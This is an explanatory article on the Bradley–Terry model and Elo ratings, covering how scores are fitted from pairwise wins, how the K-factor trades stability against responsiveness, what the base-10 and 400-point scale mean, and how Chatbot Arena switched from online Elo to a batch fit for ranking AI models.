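# Elo ratings, the Bradley–Terry model and scores learned from pairwise comparisons

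## How a score is inferred from pairwise comparisons

The Bradley–Terry model uses a record of pairwise wins and losses to estimate a score for each item. The difference between two items' scores gives the probability that one beats the other. The Elo rating, which chess federations use to rank players, is a running estimate of nearly the same score. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) lists other uses of the model in college sports, wine tasting, journal citations, animal behaviour and the development of large language models.

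An *item* is anything being compared, such as a chess player, an AI model, or one response to a prompt (the text a user sends to an AI model). A *score* is the number that a statistical model assigns to an item so that the differences between scores predict the outcomes of comparisons. A chess rating is one kind of score.

### From wins and losses to a number

Take four chess players and an invented record of 90 games, none of them drawn. Each row gives one player's wins.

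| Player | Against A | Against B | Against C | Against D | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 20 of 30 | never met | never met | 20 of 30 |
| B | 10 of 30 | – | 20 of 30 | never met | 30 of 60 |
| C | never met | 10 of 30 | – | 10 of 30 | 20 of 60 |
| D | never met | never met | 20 of 30 | – | 20 of 30 |

A and D have the same win percentage, two wins in three. But A played B, while D played C, who loses to B two times in three. A's record is plainly better because B is the stronger opponent, and the percentage doesn't reflect that.

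In *The Rating of Chessplayers, Past and Present* (1978), the physicist Arpad Elo notes that earlier chess rating systems all combined a player's percentage score with the ratings of the opponents. He accepted this idea but objected that a formula without a derivation "is likely to contain hidden assumptions", and he wanted to start from probabilities instead. The task is then to find a number for each player that would make this table of results unsurprising.

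The Bradley–Terry model infers scores from odds. If a player wins with probability p, the odds on that player are p divided by 1 − p, so winning two games in three corresponds to odds of 2 to 1. The model gives every player a positive number, called a *strength*, and assumes that the odds between two players equal the ratio of their strengths. If C has strength 1, then B and D each have strength 2, because each beats C at odds of 2 to 1. A beats B at 2 to 1, so A has strength 4. These four numbers reproduce every result in the table. They also account for the strength of each player's opponents, which win percentages ignore. B and D are equally strong, although D won two thirds of the time and B only half. A is twice as strong as D, although their win percentages are identical.

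Write a and b for the strengths of A and B. If the odds are a to b, the probability that A wins is

p = a / (a + b)

This is the first of the two usual forms of the model. The second uses scores, and the score of an item is the natural logarithm of its strength. In the example C has a score of 0, B and D have 0.69, and A has 1.39. To move from one form to the other, divide the top and bottom of the fraction by a, which gives 1 / (1 + b/a). Since a is exp(score A) and b is exp(score B), the ratio b/a is exp(−(score A − score B)), and so

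p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score A − score B)))

For A against B the gap is 0.69, exp(−0.69) is one half, and 1 divided by 1.5 is two thirds, as it should be.

The Bradley–Terry model can be stated more compactly using log-odds. The *log-odds* of a result with probability p are the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p). Even chances have log-odds of 0, odds of 2 to 1 have log-odds of 0.69, and odds of 1 to 2 have log-odds of −0.69. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so in the model the log-odds of A beating B equal A's score minus B's score. A gap of one unit on this scale, called a *natural unit*, corresponds to odds of about 2.72 to 1, or a 73% chance of winning. A gap of two units gives 88%, and three gives 95%. Chess federations use much smaller units, so their numbers are larger.

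The *link function* is the curve that turns a score gap into a probability. The one above is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that passes through 50% at a gap of zero and flattens towards 0% and 100% at the ends. It is the usual choice, but any rising curve works if the two players' chances always sum to 100%.

### Additivity

Although A and C have never met, the model predicts that A, with strength 4, will beat C, with strength 1, at odds of 4 to 1, or 80% of the time. These odds are the product of the 2-to-1 odds of A over B and the 2-to-1 odds of B over C. Log-odds are added instead of multiplied, so 0.69 plus 0.69 gives 1.39. The A–C gap in log-odds must equal the A–B gap plus the B–C gap, a property called *additivity*.

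Additivity makes the method useful because it lets us compare items that have never been compared directly. It also restricts which results the scores can fit. If A and C played 30 games and split them 15–15, no scores could reproduce all three results among A, B and C, and the best-fitting scores would match none of the three exactly.

Additivity of log-odds also implies the Bradley–Terry model, provided it holds for every triple of items and no outcome is certain, since certainty would make the odds infinite. Hamilton and colleagues credit I. J. Good with deriving the model in 1955 from the equivalent requirement that odds multiply along a chain. In a short version of the argument, we choose any item as a reference and define every other item's score as its log-odds of beating that reference. By additivity, the log-odds of A beating B are the log-odds of A beating the reference plus the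 log-odds of the reference beating B. The first term is A's score and the second is minus B's score, so the sum is A's score minus B's, which is the Bradley–Terry model.

Additivity allows circles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If each pair plays one game, this circle has probability 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/5, or about 9%. The reverse circle, in which A beats C, C beats B and B beats A, has the same probability, 4/5 × 1/3 × 1/3. Luck alone would therefore produce a circle in nearly one in five such tournaments. The model does rule out circles that are more likely in one direction than in the other, as would happen if one player always played rock, another paper and the third scissors.

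Thomas Jech offered an argument in 1983 for why the odds multiply. Suppose A and C can only be compared through B, and each plays B once. We award the comparison to A if A beats B and B beats C, to C if C beats B and B beats A, and to nobody otherwise. In the example, the first outcome has probability 4/9 and the second 1/9, so the odds are 4 to 1 in A's favor. Jech concluded that this was the only correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim that Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". They are right to hesitate, because the argument gives a sensible rule for reading indirect evidence, but A and C might still produce quite different results when they play each other, for instance if C's style troubles A.

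### Only gaps matter

Adding 10 to every score in the example does not change the predicted probabilities, because they depend only on the gaps between scores. Adding a constant to every score multiplies every strength by a constant, which leaves the ratios between strengths unchanged.

A single score therefore has no meaning until someone fixes a zero point. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, sets the average score to zero, so an item's strength is its odds of beating an average item. With this convention, the strengths in the example are 2 for A, 1 for B and D, and one half for C. Chess ratings do not use this convention. Elo chose 2000 as his reference point for a strong club player because the number was already traditional in chess, and he acknowledged that other numbers would have worked as well.

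Multiplying every score by a constant changes the predicted odds, unlike adding a constant to every score. For example, doubling the scores would turn odds of 2 to 1 into 4 to 1. A scale with smaller units, and therefore larger numbers, needs a constant in the link function to keep the odds the same.

Two items' scores are comparable only if comparisons link the items, directly or through other items. A *pool* is a set of items linked in this way. If B and C had never played, there would be two separate pools, A with B and C with D. Adding the same amount to both scores in one pool would not change how well the scores fit any game, so the data could not show whether A is better than D.

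### Two arguments for the formula

Plenty of curves have an S shape. Two arguments from psychology give reasons for using this one, and they ask for rather different assumptions.

L. L. Thurstone, an American psychologist, proposed the older idea in 1927. In each comparison, an item's performance is its true score plus random noise, and the item with the higher performance wins. In chess, the noise is the variation between a player's good and bad days. Thurstone studied sensation and judgement, where the noise is the variation in how an item strikes the person judging it. Performances can't be observed directly. Elo, who built on the same idea, called performance in a single game "an abstraction which cannot be measured objectively".

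The weaker item wins when the difference in noise exceeds the score gap in its favour, so the distribution of that difference determines the link function. If the noise is independent for the two items and normal (a bell curve), the difference is also normal and the link function is the cumulative normal curve. If the noise instead follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell with a longer tail on the high side, the difference follows a logistic distribution and the probability is exactly a / (a + b).

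W. A. Thompson and J. Singh gave a rationale for Gumbel noise in 1967, which Hamilton and colleagues retell. Suppose a sensation arises from a very large number of small stimuli. If the sensation is their average, its distribution will be close to normal, but if it is the largest of them, its distribution will approach a Gumbel for most of the usual distributions of stimuli. The mathematics is sound, but it is doubtful that many people have chosen the logistic curve because they believed this theory. The curve is also simple to write down and easy to compute with.

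Hamilton and colleagues observe that the logistic and normal models usually give very similar fits, so for many purposes the choice between them hardly matters. In the running example, A beats C 80.6% of the time under the normal curve and 80% under the logistic. The difference grows when one side is a heavy favourite. If A beats B at odds of 9 to 1 and B beats C at 9 to 1, the logistic curve gives C about one win in 82 games against A, while the normal curve gives about one in 190. The choice therefore matters when predicting rare upsets or combining long chains of lopsided results.

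The second argument doesn't assume hidden performances. It rests on Luce's choice axiom, which R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. The axiom states that when people choose from a menu, the ratio of the probability of choosing A to that of choosing B does not depend on the other options. Suppose people choose among A, B and C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If C is removed, A must still be twice as likely to be chosen as B, so the probabilities become 4/6 and 2/6. Each item in effect has a fixed weight, and the probability of choosing it is its weight divided by the total weight of the items on the menu. For two items with weights a and b, the probability of choosing the first is a / (a + b), the same formula as before.

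Luce saw limits to the axiom. A complex choice may be made in stages, and then the outcome probably depends on how the options are grouped at each stage. For example, a diner might decide on fish first and only then read the list of fish dishes. Adding a second kind of salmon to the menu will then take customers from the first salmon but hardly any from the steak, so the ratio of salmon to steak orders changes, which the axiom rules out. In chess, each game compares only two players, and the axiom is equivalent to additivity.

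*Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (2017) points out that Thurstone's model with Gumbel noise gives the same probabilities as Luce's on menus of any length, so the two arguments lead to the same model. They show what we assume about chess players or human judges when we use that model, but not whether those assumptions are true.

The logistic curve has a more practical advantage for tournament organisers. When everyone plays everyone else equally often, the Bradley–Terry scores always rank the players by number of wins, so the ratings agree with the final table. The German mathematician Ernst Zermelo proved this, and Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber showed in 1963 that no other link function has the property, according to the statistician Mark Glickman in *Introductory note to 1928*.

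### Where the model came from

Zermelo was also the first to publish the model, in a paper that some scholars date to 1928 and others to 1929. He wanted to rate chess players fairly in tournaments where some pairs had met more often than others, and he tried the method on the New York masters' tournament of 1924. Emanuel Lasker, a mathematician who had won that tournament, wrote to him in appreciation, but according to Glickman there was little further work in the field for about 25 years. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently arrived at the same model in 1952, as a method for analysing paired comparison experiments, and it was named after them. Elo came to the subject in 1959, when the United States Chess Federation (US Chess) made him chairman of a committee to review its ratings. US Chess adopted his system in 1960, according to the World Chess Hall of Fame's *Arpad Elo*. FIDE,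 the world chess federation, followed in 1970. Like Bradley and Terry, Elo did not cite Zermelo and may never have heard of his paper.

Glickman describes Zermelo's model as the basis of Elo's system, but Elo assumed normally distributed performances, so the main curve in his book is Thurstone's. He discussed the logistic curve as an alternative that deserved serious consideration. Still, both systems give each player one number and apply a link function to the difference between two players' numbers. *Modelling Competitive Sports* (Király and Qian, 2017) calls them very closely related mathematically. Elo added a simple rule for updating the numbers as new results arrive.

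In work on AI, the winner of a comparison is often a matter of opinion. A *rater* is a person who says which of two items is better, and *preference data* are records of raters' choices. Developers and researchers use these data mainly for reward models and leaderboards. A *reward model* is a neural network that learns from preference data to score any response to a prompt, including responses no rater has seen. A *leaderboard* ranks AI models by scores computed from many people's votes between pairs of responses.

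## How the Elo update estimates Bradley–Terry scores

In the example of A, B, C and D, four strengths reproduce every result exactly. Scores rarely fit a real record exactly, so we need a way to decide which ones fit best. A *batch fit* finds the scores that best fit all the games together. The Elo update works *online*: it changes two ratings after each new game and doesn't revisit earlier games. Both methods use the same piece of calculus.

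### Fitting all the games at once

The usual criterion is *maximum likelihood*, which means choosing the scores under which the observed results were most probable. For any set of scores, the Bradley–Terry model gives a probability to each result that occurred. The product of these probabilities is the *likelihood* of the scores. A product over thousands of games is a tiny number, so statisticians work with its logarithm, which is a sum. The 30 games between A and B contribute

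20 ln p + 10 ln(1 − p)

to this log-likelihood, where p is the predicted probability that A beats B.

Now raise A's score slightly. A game that A won contributes ln p, which rises at a rate of 1 − p per natural unit. A game that A lost contributes ln(1 − p), which falls at a rate of p. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, both cases have the same slope:

slope = result − p

Adding up A's games gives the slope of the whole log-likelihood, which is the number of games A won minus the number the model predicts A would win. At the maximum this slope is zero for every item. The best scores are therefore the ones at which each item's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

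W = Σ n · a / (a + b)

Here W is the item's number of wins, a is its strength, b is the strength of an opponent, n is the number of games against that opponent, and the sum runs over all opponents. Szczecinski and Djebbi (2019), in *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm*, note that the log-likelihood has no lesser peaks where a search could get stuck. If a best set of scores exists, it is unique, except that the same constant can be added to every score.

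For a given set of pairings, this condition depends only on each player's total number of wins. Two tournaments with the same pairings and the same totals therefore give the players the same scores, regardless of who beat whom. For example, if A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the fit gives all three players the same score, as it would if every result were reversed.

The condition rarely has a solution we can write down directly, because every strength depends on all the others. Zermelo instead started from a guess and repeatedly multiplied each strength by the ratio of actual to predicted wins. Each new strength is W divided by Σ n / (a + b), where a and b are the old strengths.

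Suppose all four players in the example start with a strength of 1, so the model predicts even chances in every game. It predicts 15 wins for A in 30 games, but A won 20, so A's strength becomes 20/15, or 1.33. It predicts 30 wins for B in 60 games, which matches the result, so B stays at 1. It also predicts 30 wins for C in 60 games, but C won only 20 and drops to 0.67. D rises to 1.33, like A. In the second round, the model predicts 17.1 wins for A against B, still too few, so A's strength rises by a further factor of 20/17.1. It now predicts 22 wins for C, so C falls again. Dividing every strength by C's makes the rounds easier to compare.

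| Strength relative to C | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After one round | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1 | 2.00 |
| After two rounds | 2.57 | 1.60 | 1 | 2.20 |
| Limit | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The first round correctly separates D from C but gives A and D the same score, because they have the same win percentage. The second round starts to account for A's stronger opponent. Progress then slows. A's strength relative to C is about 3.7 after ten rounds and 3.97 after twenty.

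According to *Convergence analysis of a family of Zermelo-type iterations for the Bradley–Terry model* (2026), Zermelo's method raises the log-likelihood as it runs and reaches the maximum from any positive starting point if a finite solution exists, but it can be slow. Newman found an equally simple iteration that gives the same scores and is over a hundred times faster in some cases.

### When no finite score fits

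Suppose D had won all 30 games against C. At the best score, D's predicted wins would have to equal 30, but the model predicts fewer than 30 at any finite gap. Raising D's score would always make the record more probable, so no finite score would be best.

The same thing can happen to groups. Suppose instead that B had won all 30 games against C and the other results were unchanged. All four players would still belong to one pool, and nobody would have a perfect record. But neither A nor B would have lost to C or D, so raising A's and B's scores by the same amount would always improve the fit.

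A finite solution exists when, however we split the items into two groups, each group has beaten the other at least once. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) credits Zermelo and L. R. Ford (1957) with proving that this condition is necessary and sufficient. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) describes the condition using a diagram with an arrow from each winner to each item it has beaten. The condition holds if we can get from any item to any other by following the arrows. When it fails, some estimated win probabilities can reach 0 or 1, as Butler and Whelan explain in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*.

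Nobody can check the condition until the results are known. It is more likely to hold when there are many comparisons and the scores are close together.

Chess federations face this problem whenever a newcomer wins every game, because no finite rating difference is the right one for a perfect score. FIDE (2023) calls the difference "necessarily indeterminate" and lists it as a notional 800 points. FIDE also adds two imaginary draws against opponents rated 1800 to each newcomer's results, so no newcomer is rated on a perfect score. A player who wins all five games against opponents averaging 1800 then has six points out of seven, which FIDE's table converts to 309 points above the opposition, for a first rating of 2109. Without the two draws, the notional figure would put the player at 2600.

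### One game at a time

After each game, the Elo update changes a player's rating by

K × (actual result − expected score)

The *K-factor*, K, is a constant that sets how far one result can move a rating. The *expected score* is the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw. Without draws, it equals p, and the term in brackets is the slope from the batch fit, computed for a single game.

In optimisation, a *gradient step* moves each number a short distance in the direction that improves the quantity being optimised fastest. A gradient step on the log-likelihood of one game therefore adds a small constant times (result − p) to one player's score. The opponent's slope has the opposite sign, so the opponent's score changes by the same amount in the other direction. This is the Elo update. Király and Qian made the connection in 2017, and Szczecinski and Djebbi give the full derivation.

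One natural unit equals 400/ln(10), or about 174, Elo points, as the next section explains. The gradient step size in natural units is therefore K · ln(10)/400, which is 0.058 for K = 10 and 0.184 for K = 32.

Suppose a player rated 1600 meets one rated 1500, with K = 20. The favourite's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 0.64. If the favourite wins, their rating rises by 20 × 0.36, or 7.2 points. If they lose, it drops by 20 × 0.64, or 12.8 points. The opponent's rating moves by the same amount in the other direction. If 0.64 is the right probability, the favourite gains 7.2 points 64% of the time and loses 12.8 points 36% of the time, so the average change is zero. A rating drifts up or down only when the player wins more or less often than predicted.

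A draw counts as half a win, so a draw here would cost the favourite 2.8 points. The Bradley–Terry model has no draws, but Szczecinski and Djebbi found a model with draws for which the update is still a gradient step. In that model, the chance of a win is p², the chance of a loss is (1 − p)² and the chance of a draw is 2p(1 − p), as if each game consisted of two hidden games and winning one each counted as a draw. For the favourite above, this gives 41% wins, 46% draws and 13% losses. It also implies that equal players draw exactly half their games, whatever the game. The update doesn't estimate how common draws are.

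A batch fit uses the same corrections as Elo, but adds them up over the whole record of games and keeps adjusting the scores until each player's sum is zero. Elo applies each correction once, using the players' current ratings. FIDE's practice is slightly closer to a batch fit, because it adds up a player's corrections over a rating period and publishes new ratings on the first of each month.

### What the K-factor costs and buys

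Two players start at 1500 with K = 20 and play 20 games. The first player wins the first ten and loses the last ten. A batch fit gives them equal scores, since each has won half the games. Under the Elo update, the first player leads by 157 points after ten games but finishes 68 points behind. If the ten losses had come first, the same player would have finished 68 points ahead.

This is a fault if neither player's strength changed during the match, because the order of results was then luck and the gap of 68 points is an error. But if the first player was tiring or the second was learning, the later games are better evidence of who is stronger now. A fixed K gives recent games more weight, so ratings follow players who improve or decline, but they also keep moving when nobody changes.

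We can work out how much they move. Suppose that a player's true strength is constant, the opponents' ratings are accurate, and the player's own rating is wrong by a small error. Write m for the step size in natural units and v for the long-run variance of the error. Each game has two effects:

- The correction shrinks the error by a fraction of about m · p(1 − p), because the slope of the logistic curve is p(1 − p). This removes about 2m · p(1 − p) · v from the variance.
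- The luck of the result adds a random amount. A win-or-lose result has variance p(1 − p), so this adds m² · p(1 − p).

In the long run the two effects balance, p(1 − p) cancels, and v = m/2. In Elo points the variance is 86.9 × K, so the rating fluctuates around its true value with a standard deviation of about √(86.9 × K) points. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (Szczecinski, 2026) gives the same formula and tests it by simulating 30 players. With an average K of 20, the formula predicts a variance of about 1,740, and the simulation gave 1,762. At K = 60 the formula predicts 5,220 and the simulation gave about 5,800, so the approximation becomes less accurate as K grows.

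A smaller K makes a rating steadier but slower to correct. For evenly matched opponents, an error shrinks on average by a fraction equal to a quarter of the step size per game.

| K | Step in natural units | Standard deviation, in points | Games to halve an old error | Share of an old error left after 30 games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.058 | 29 | 48 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.115 | 42 | 24 | 42% |
| 32 | 0.184 | 53 | 15 | 25% |
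| 40 | 0.230 | 59 | 12 | 18% |

FIDE deals with the trade-off by using several values of K. A newcomer has K = 40 for the first 30 games, most other players have K = 20, and K drops permanently to 10 once a player reaches a rating of 2400. Players under 18 keep K = 40 as long as they are rated below 2300, presumably because they tend to improve quickly. If K times the number of games in a rating period would exceed 700, FIDE lowers K, so someone who plays 50 games at K = 20 is rated with K = 14.

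Lowering K as a player gains experience has a statistical justification. Szczecinski and Tihon (2021), in *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating*, derive the update from a method that also tracks how uncertain each score is. K then corresponds to the variance of the score estimate, which falls as games accumulate, so each of a player's first few games should move the rating more than the hundredth.

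Thirty games is also traditionally considered enough for a new rating to become reliable. Aldous (2017), in *Elo Ratings and the Sports Model*, describes "30 matches suffice" as a much-copied claim and reports simulations that cast doubt on it. The table supports that doubt, since even at K = 40 nearly a fifth of the initial error remains after 30 games. Szczecinski's rule of thumb for K = 20 is 70 to 104 games. He examined six years of FIFA's men's football ranking, which also uses an Elo update, and found that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not converged.

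The fluctuations also make a small gap between two ratings weak evidence of which player is stronger. If both ratings have independent errors, the standard deviation of their difference is about √(174 · K), or 42 points at K = 10. A player who leads by that much has about an 84% chance of being the stronger one. Szczecinski notes that in FIDE's March 2026 list, neighbours among the top 20 were less than 20 points apart, too little to say with confidence which was better.

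Noisy ratings also exaggerate differences in skill. A player with a very high rating is probably a strong player who has also been lucky, so the favourite wins somewhat less often than the formula predicts. In Szczecinski's simulation with K = 60, predictions were best when he divided the rating gaps by 1.45. At K = 20 the best divisor was 1.13, and using it hardly improved the predictions.

### Convergence without settling

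Aldous proved that if players' strengths stay fixed and opponents meet at random, the ratings approach a *stationary distribution*. Individual ratings keep moving, but their pattern of fluctuation becomes fixed and doesn't depend on where they started. Cortez and Tossounian (2026) proved in *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* that the ratings approach this distribution exponentially fast. They also showed that for small K the average distance between ratings and true strengths is at most of order √K, in line with the approximation above.

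If the ratings fluctuate around the true scores, averaging them over time should remove most of the noise. Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti (2024), in *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains*, proved that this works for ratings averaged after an initial stretch of games, provided the Bradley–Terry model holds and the step size is suitably small. For well-connected schedules, the error in the averages falls at nearly the same rate as the best known guarantees for batch fits. Their proof concerns a variant of Elo that caps the ratings, although in their experiments ratings stayed bounded without a cap when the steps were small.

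The result describes how the error shrinks, but a federation can't use it to work out how many games it needs. If all true scores lie within M natural units of zero, the bound on the squared error contains the factor exp(4M), which is over 160,000 when M is 3 (about 520 Elo points). Real errors are surely far smaller than the bound.

The average of the ratings is also slightly biased, and Olesker-Taylor and Zanetti's bound on the bias grows with the step size. The predicted win rates are not biased in the same way, because once a rating is neither rising nor falling on average, its average correction must be zero, so the player's expected wins match the actual wins in the long run. This is the batch condition, except that it holds for an average over fluctuating ratings.

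### An updating rule and a statistical model

*Elo Ratings in the Presense of Intransitivity* (2024) observes that Elo is both a model of game outcomes and an algorithm for estimating ratings. This double meaning makes it hard to interpret the common statements that Elo is the Bradley–Terry model, or that a leaderboard has switched from one to the other. The Bradley–Terry model is the claim that score gaps determine the odds in a particular way, which can be true or false of a set of results. The Elo update is a procedure for changing ratings, so we judge it by its accuracy and speed instead.

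The Elo update and the Bradley–Terry model can be used separately. A batch fit uses the model without the update. Rémi Coulom's *Whole-History Rating* also does this, but it assumes that each player's score changes over time and estimates its whole course from the full record. Elo's own rule used the update without the Bradley–Terry model, because it calculated the expected score from the normal curve.

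The modern Elo rule is a gradient step for the logistic model, but Szczecinski and Tihon show that Elo's original rule was not one for the normal model. Under the normal model, the gradient contains an extra factor that depends on the rating gap, and Elo's rule leaves it out. The factor is about one and a half times as large for a favourite with a 98% chance of winning as it is in an even game. This makes sense because extreme upsets are rarer under the normal curve than under the logistic, so they are stronger evidence that the ratings were wrong. In a later paper, Szczecinski proves that the simple rule matches the gradient step only for the logistic curve. He adds that the difference isn't critical in practice, since a gradient step on one game only approximates the best fit.

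### Chatbot Arena's change of method

Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare responses from two AI models and vote for the better one, had to choose between the two ways of estimating. It opened in May 2023 and ranked the models with an online Elo update. In December 2023, when the site had over 130,000 votes on more than 40 models, LMSYS, which ran it, described in its announcement *Chatbot Arena* a "transition from the online Elo system to the Bradley-Terry model".

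The organisers found that the Elo ratings varied a good deal. They tried to find a K small enough to keep the ratings stable but large enough to let new models climb quickly. Eventually they shuffled the votes into 1,000 random orders, ran the Elo update on each, and combined the results. This gave stable ratings, but the confidence intervals were too wide because they included noise from the online update as well as the uncertainty in the votes.

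LMSYS gave two reasons for replacing the Elo update with a batch fit. First, it had the full history of votes in one place, so it did not need a rule that a clerk could apply to two players at a time, as a chess federation did in the 1960s. Second, most AI models are static. A chess player may improve, but a model with fixed parameters does not change, so there is no reason to give recent votes more weight.

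Both reasons concern how the scores are estimated. The formula for predicting votes from score gaps stayed the same, and LMSYS kept publishing the results as "Arena Elo" ratings. The two methods gave very similar average ratings and almost identical rankings. The main improvement was in the confidence intervals, which became wider for new models with few votes than for other models, as they should be.

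The second reason has exceptions, as LMSYS acknowledged. A company can change a model that it hosts without telling anyone. The site had combined the votes for the March and June versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. When it separated them, the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152, which gives the older version a 57% chance of winning a direct comparison. LMSYS couldn't tell whether visitors really preferred the older version. The mix of visitors and prompts might have changed after July, or the older version might have benefited from never having been compared with newer models. A batch fit assumes that the models, the raters and their questions all stay the same.

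### Elo on data that break the model

If the Elo update were only a way of estimating Bradley–Terry scores, it should do badly where the Bradley–Terry model is false. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) tested this in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* on eight datasets, including 11.6 million online chess games and 1.5 million Chatbot Arena votes.

They first tested whether the Bradley–Terry model holds. They split each dataset in half at random, estimated scores from one half, and fitted a new set of Bradley–Terry scores to the other. They then checked whether adding the first set of scores, entered separately for the two players, improved predictions of the results in the second half. If only the gap between the players' scores matters, the addition should not help. The test rejected the model for most of the datasets. It found no violation for the Chatbot Arena votes or for Hearthstone, a card game, but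 a second version, designed to detect circular patterns in data with many comparisons per item, rejected the model for both. With so many games, however, a test can detect departures too small to matter in practice.

Tang and his colleagues then compared rating methods by how well they predicted each game before it was played. TrueSkill is close to Elo but uses the normal curve and tracks how uncertain each rating is. Elo2k gives each item several numbers instead of one, which lets it represent cycles like rock-paper-scissors. The pairwise method ignores scores and uses the past win rate of each pair. The table gives the average of −ln(the probability assigned to the actual result), so lower is better. Always predicting 50% would give 0.693.

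| Dataset | Items | Games per item | Elo | TrueSkill | Elo2k | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 22,000 | 39 | 0.5713 | 0.5828 | 0.5832 | 0.6753 |
| Renju | 5,000 | 50 | 0.6039 | 0.5995 | 0.6109 | 0.6688 |
| Tennis | 7,000 | 53 | 0.6242 | 0.6209 | 0.6365 | 0.6820 |
| Go | 426,000 | 60 | 0.6443 | 0.6321 | 0.6372 | not given |
| Chess | 185,000 | 125 | 0.6391 | 0.6308 | 0.6387 | not given |
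| Scrabble | 15,000 | 201 | 0.6730 | 0.6756 | 0.6787 | 0.6894 |
| Hearthstone | 27 deck types | 4,626 | 0.6898 | 0.6894 | 0.6847 | 0.6853 |
| Chatbot Arena | 129 AI models | 23,157 | 0.6607 | 0.6611 | 0.6611 | 0.6619 |

Plain Elo beat Elo2k on five of the eight datasets, although Elo2k can represent everything Elo can and more. Elo lost to Elo2k narrowly on chess and by more on Go. But TrueSkill, which also gives each player a single main score, beat Elo2k on both. Hearthstone was the only dataset where the more flexible methods beat all the single-score ones.

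Tang and colleagues explain this by dividing the prediction error into two parts. The first is the error that would remain with the best fixed scores, chosen after seeing all the results. The second, called *regret*, is the extra error from having to learn the scores along the way. A more flexible method reduces the first part but usually increases the second, because it has more to learn. In the chess data, the pairwise method would have to estimate about 17 billion win rates, one for each pair of players, from fewer than 12 million games, while Elo would have to estimate 185,000 ratings.

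The Elo update is a gradient step on a function with a single peak, so with suitable step sizes its average regret is at most a constant times √(N/T), where N is the number of players and T the number of games. This bound holds for any sequence of results, even if the results don't follow the Bradley–Terry model or the players' strengths change. Elo therefore predicts well whenever some set of Bradley–Terry scores fits the results reasonably well and there are enough games to learn from.

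Simulations supported the explanation. Tang and colleagues generated 100,000 games from models that violate Bradley–Terry but still have a consistent order of strength. With 1,000 players and about 200 games each, Elo predicted better than the more flexible methods. With 100 players and 2,000 games each, the more flexible methods could predict better than Elo. Hearthstone, with over 4,600 games per deck type, fits this pattern.

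Elo came out ahead by only 0.0004 on the Chatbot Arena votes. Sparse data can hardly be the reason, since these votes are by far the densest data in the table, with 23,000 for each model. More likely, they depart from the Bradley–Terry model only slightly, so a more flexible method has little to gain.

Good predictions also don't guarantee a correct ranking. Tang and colleagues show that when some pairs meet much more often than others, Elo can put players in the wrong order, even if a consistent order exists and the number of games is unlimited. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores then depend on the schedule, and a smaller K doesn't remove the error.

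## What the base of 10 and the 400 points mean

Most modern versions of the Elo update calculate the expected score as

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where D is the player's rating minus the opponent's. The Bradley–Terry formula has the same form, but it uses e instead of 10 and has no divisor. The two formulas differ only in the units of the gap.

### One constant instead of two

We can write any power of 10 as a power of e, because 10 equals e raised to ln(10), which is about 2.303. So

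10^(−D/400) = exp(−D × ln(10)/400) = exp(−D/173.7)

The 10 and the 400 affect the result only through 400/ln(10), which is 173.7. Dividing a gap in Elo points by 173.7 converts it to natural units. Every prediction stays the same if we replace the 10 and the 400 with e and 173.7, with 100 and 800, or with 2 and 120.4. The base-2 version is useful for mental arithmetic because every 120 points double the odds. In the first example, where A, B, C and D had strengths of 4, 2, 1 and 2, B and D are 120 points above C, and A is 241 points above C.

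The base of 10 and the 400 points therefore only set the scale of the ratings and don't reflect anything about chess. A federation could print its ratings in natural units, and a 2600 player would then be 3.45 units above a 2000 player instead of 600 points. If it also shrank the K-factor by the same ratio, the predictions and the ranking would not change. Readers would still need to know the scale to turn a rating gap into a probability.

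| Rating gap | Natural units | Expected score of the higher-rated player | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.10 | 52.6% | 1.11 to 1 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 64.0% | 1.78 to 1 |
| 200 | 1.15 | 76.0% | 3.16 to 1 |
| 400 | 2.30 | 90.9% | 10 to 1 |
| 800 | 4.61 | 99.0% | 100 to 1 |

Together, the base of 10 and the 400 points mean only that every 400 points of rating difference multiply the odds by 10. The expected score rises by less as the difference grows. The first 200 points raise it by 26 percentage points, the next 200 by 15, and the 400 after that by only 8. Between well-matched players, seven rating points add about one percentage point.

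In chess, a draw counts as half a win in these percentages. The same rating gap, with an expected score of 76%, could mean 76% wins and 24% losses, or 52% wins, 48% draws and no losses.

### The starting value

Only the gaps between ratings matter, so a system can start new players at 1500, 1000 or any other number. Ascent Stats' *Converting Bradley-Terry model parameters to Elo ratings* gives the general conversion, which multiplies the natural logarithm of an item's strength by 400/ln(10) and adds an arbitrary constant. It suggests choosing the constant so that the average competitor in international sport climbing has a rating of 2000.

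Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any predicted vote, and Chatbot Arena's older code provides an example. In a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and code, the batch fit adds 1000 to every score, then shifts them all again so that LLaMA-13B, an early model from Meta, has exactly 800. The second shift cancels the first.

The zero point of a reward model's scores is also arbitrary. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) subtracted each of their reward models' average score on a fixed set of several thousand samples before plotting the models' scores together.

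### Where the 400 comes from

Elo assumed that a player's performances are normally distributed and set their standard deviation at 200 points. Under that assumption, a player performs within 200 points of their rating in about two games out of three. FIDE still describes its scale as "an arbitrary one with a class interval set at 200 points". A class is a band of ratings. US Chess, for example, places players rated from 1800 to 1999 in Class A.

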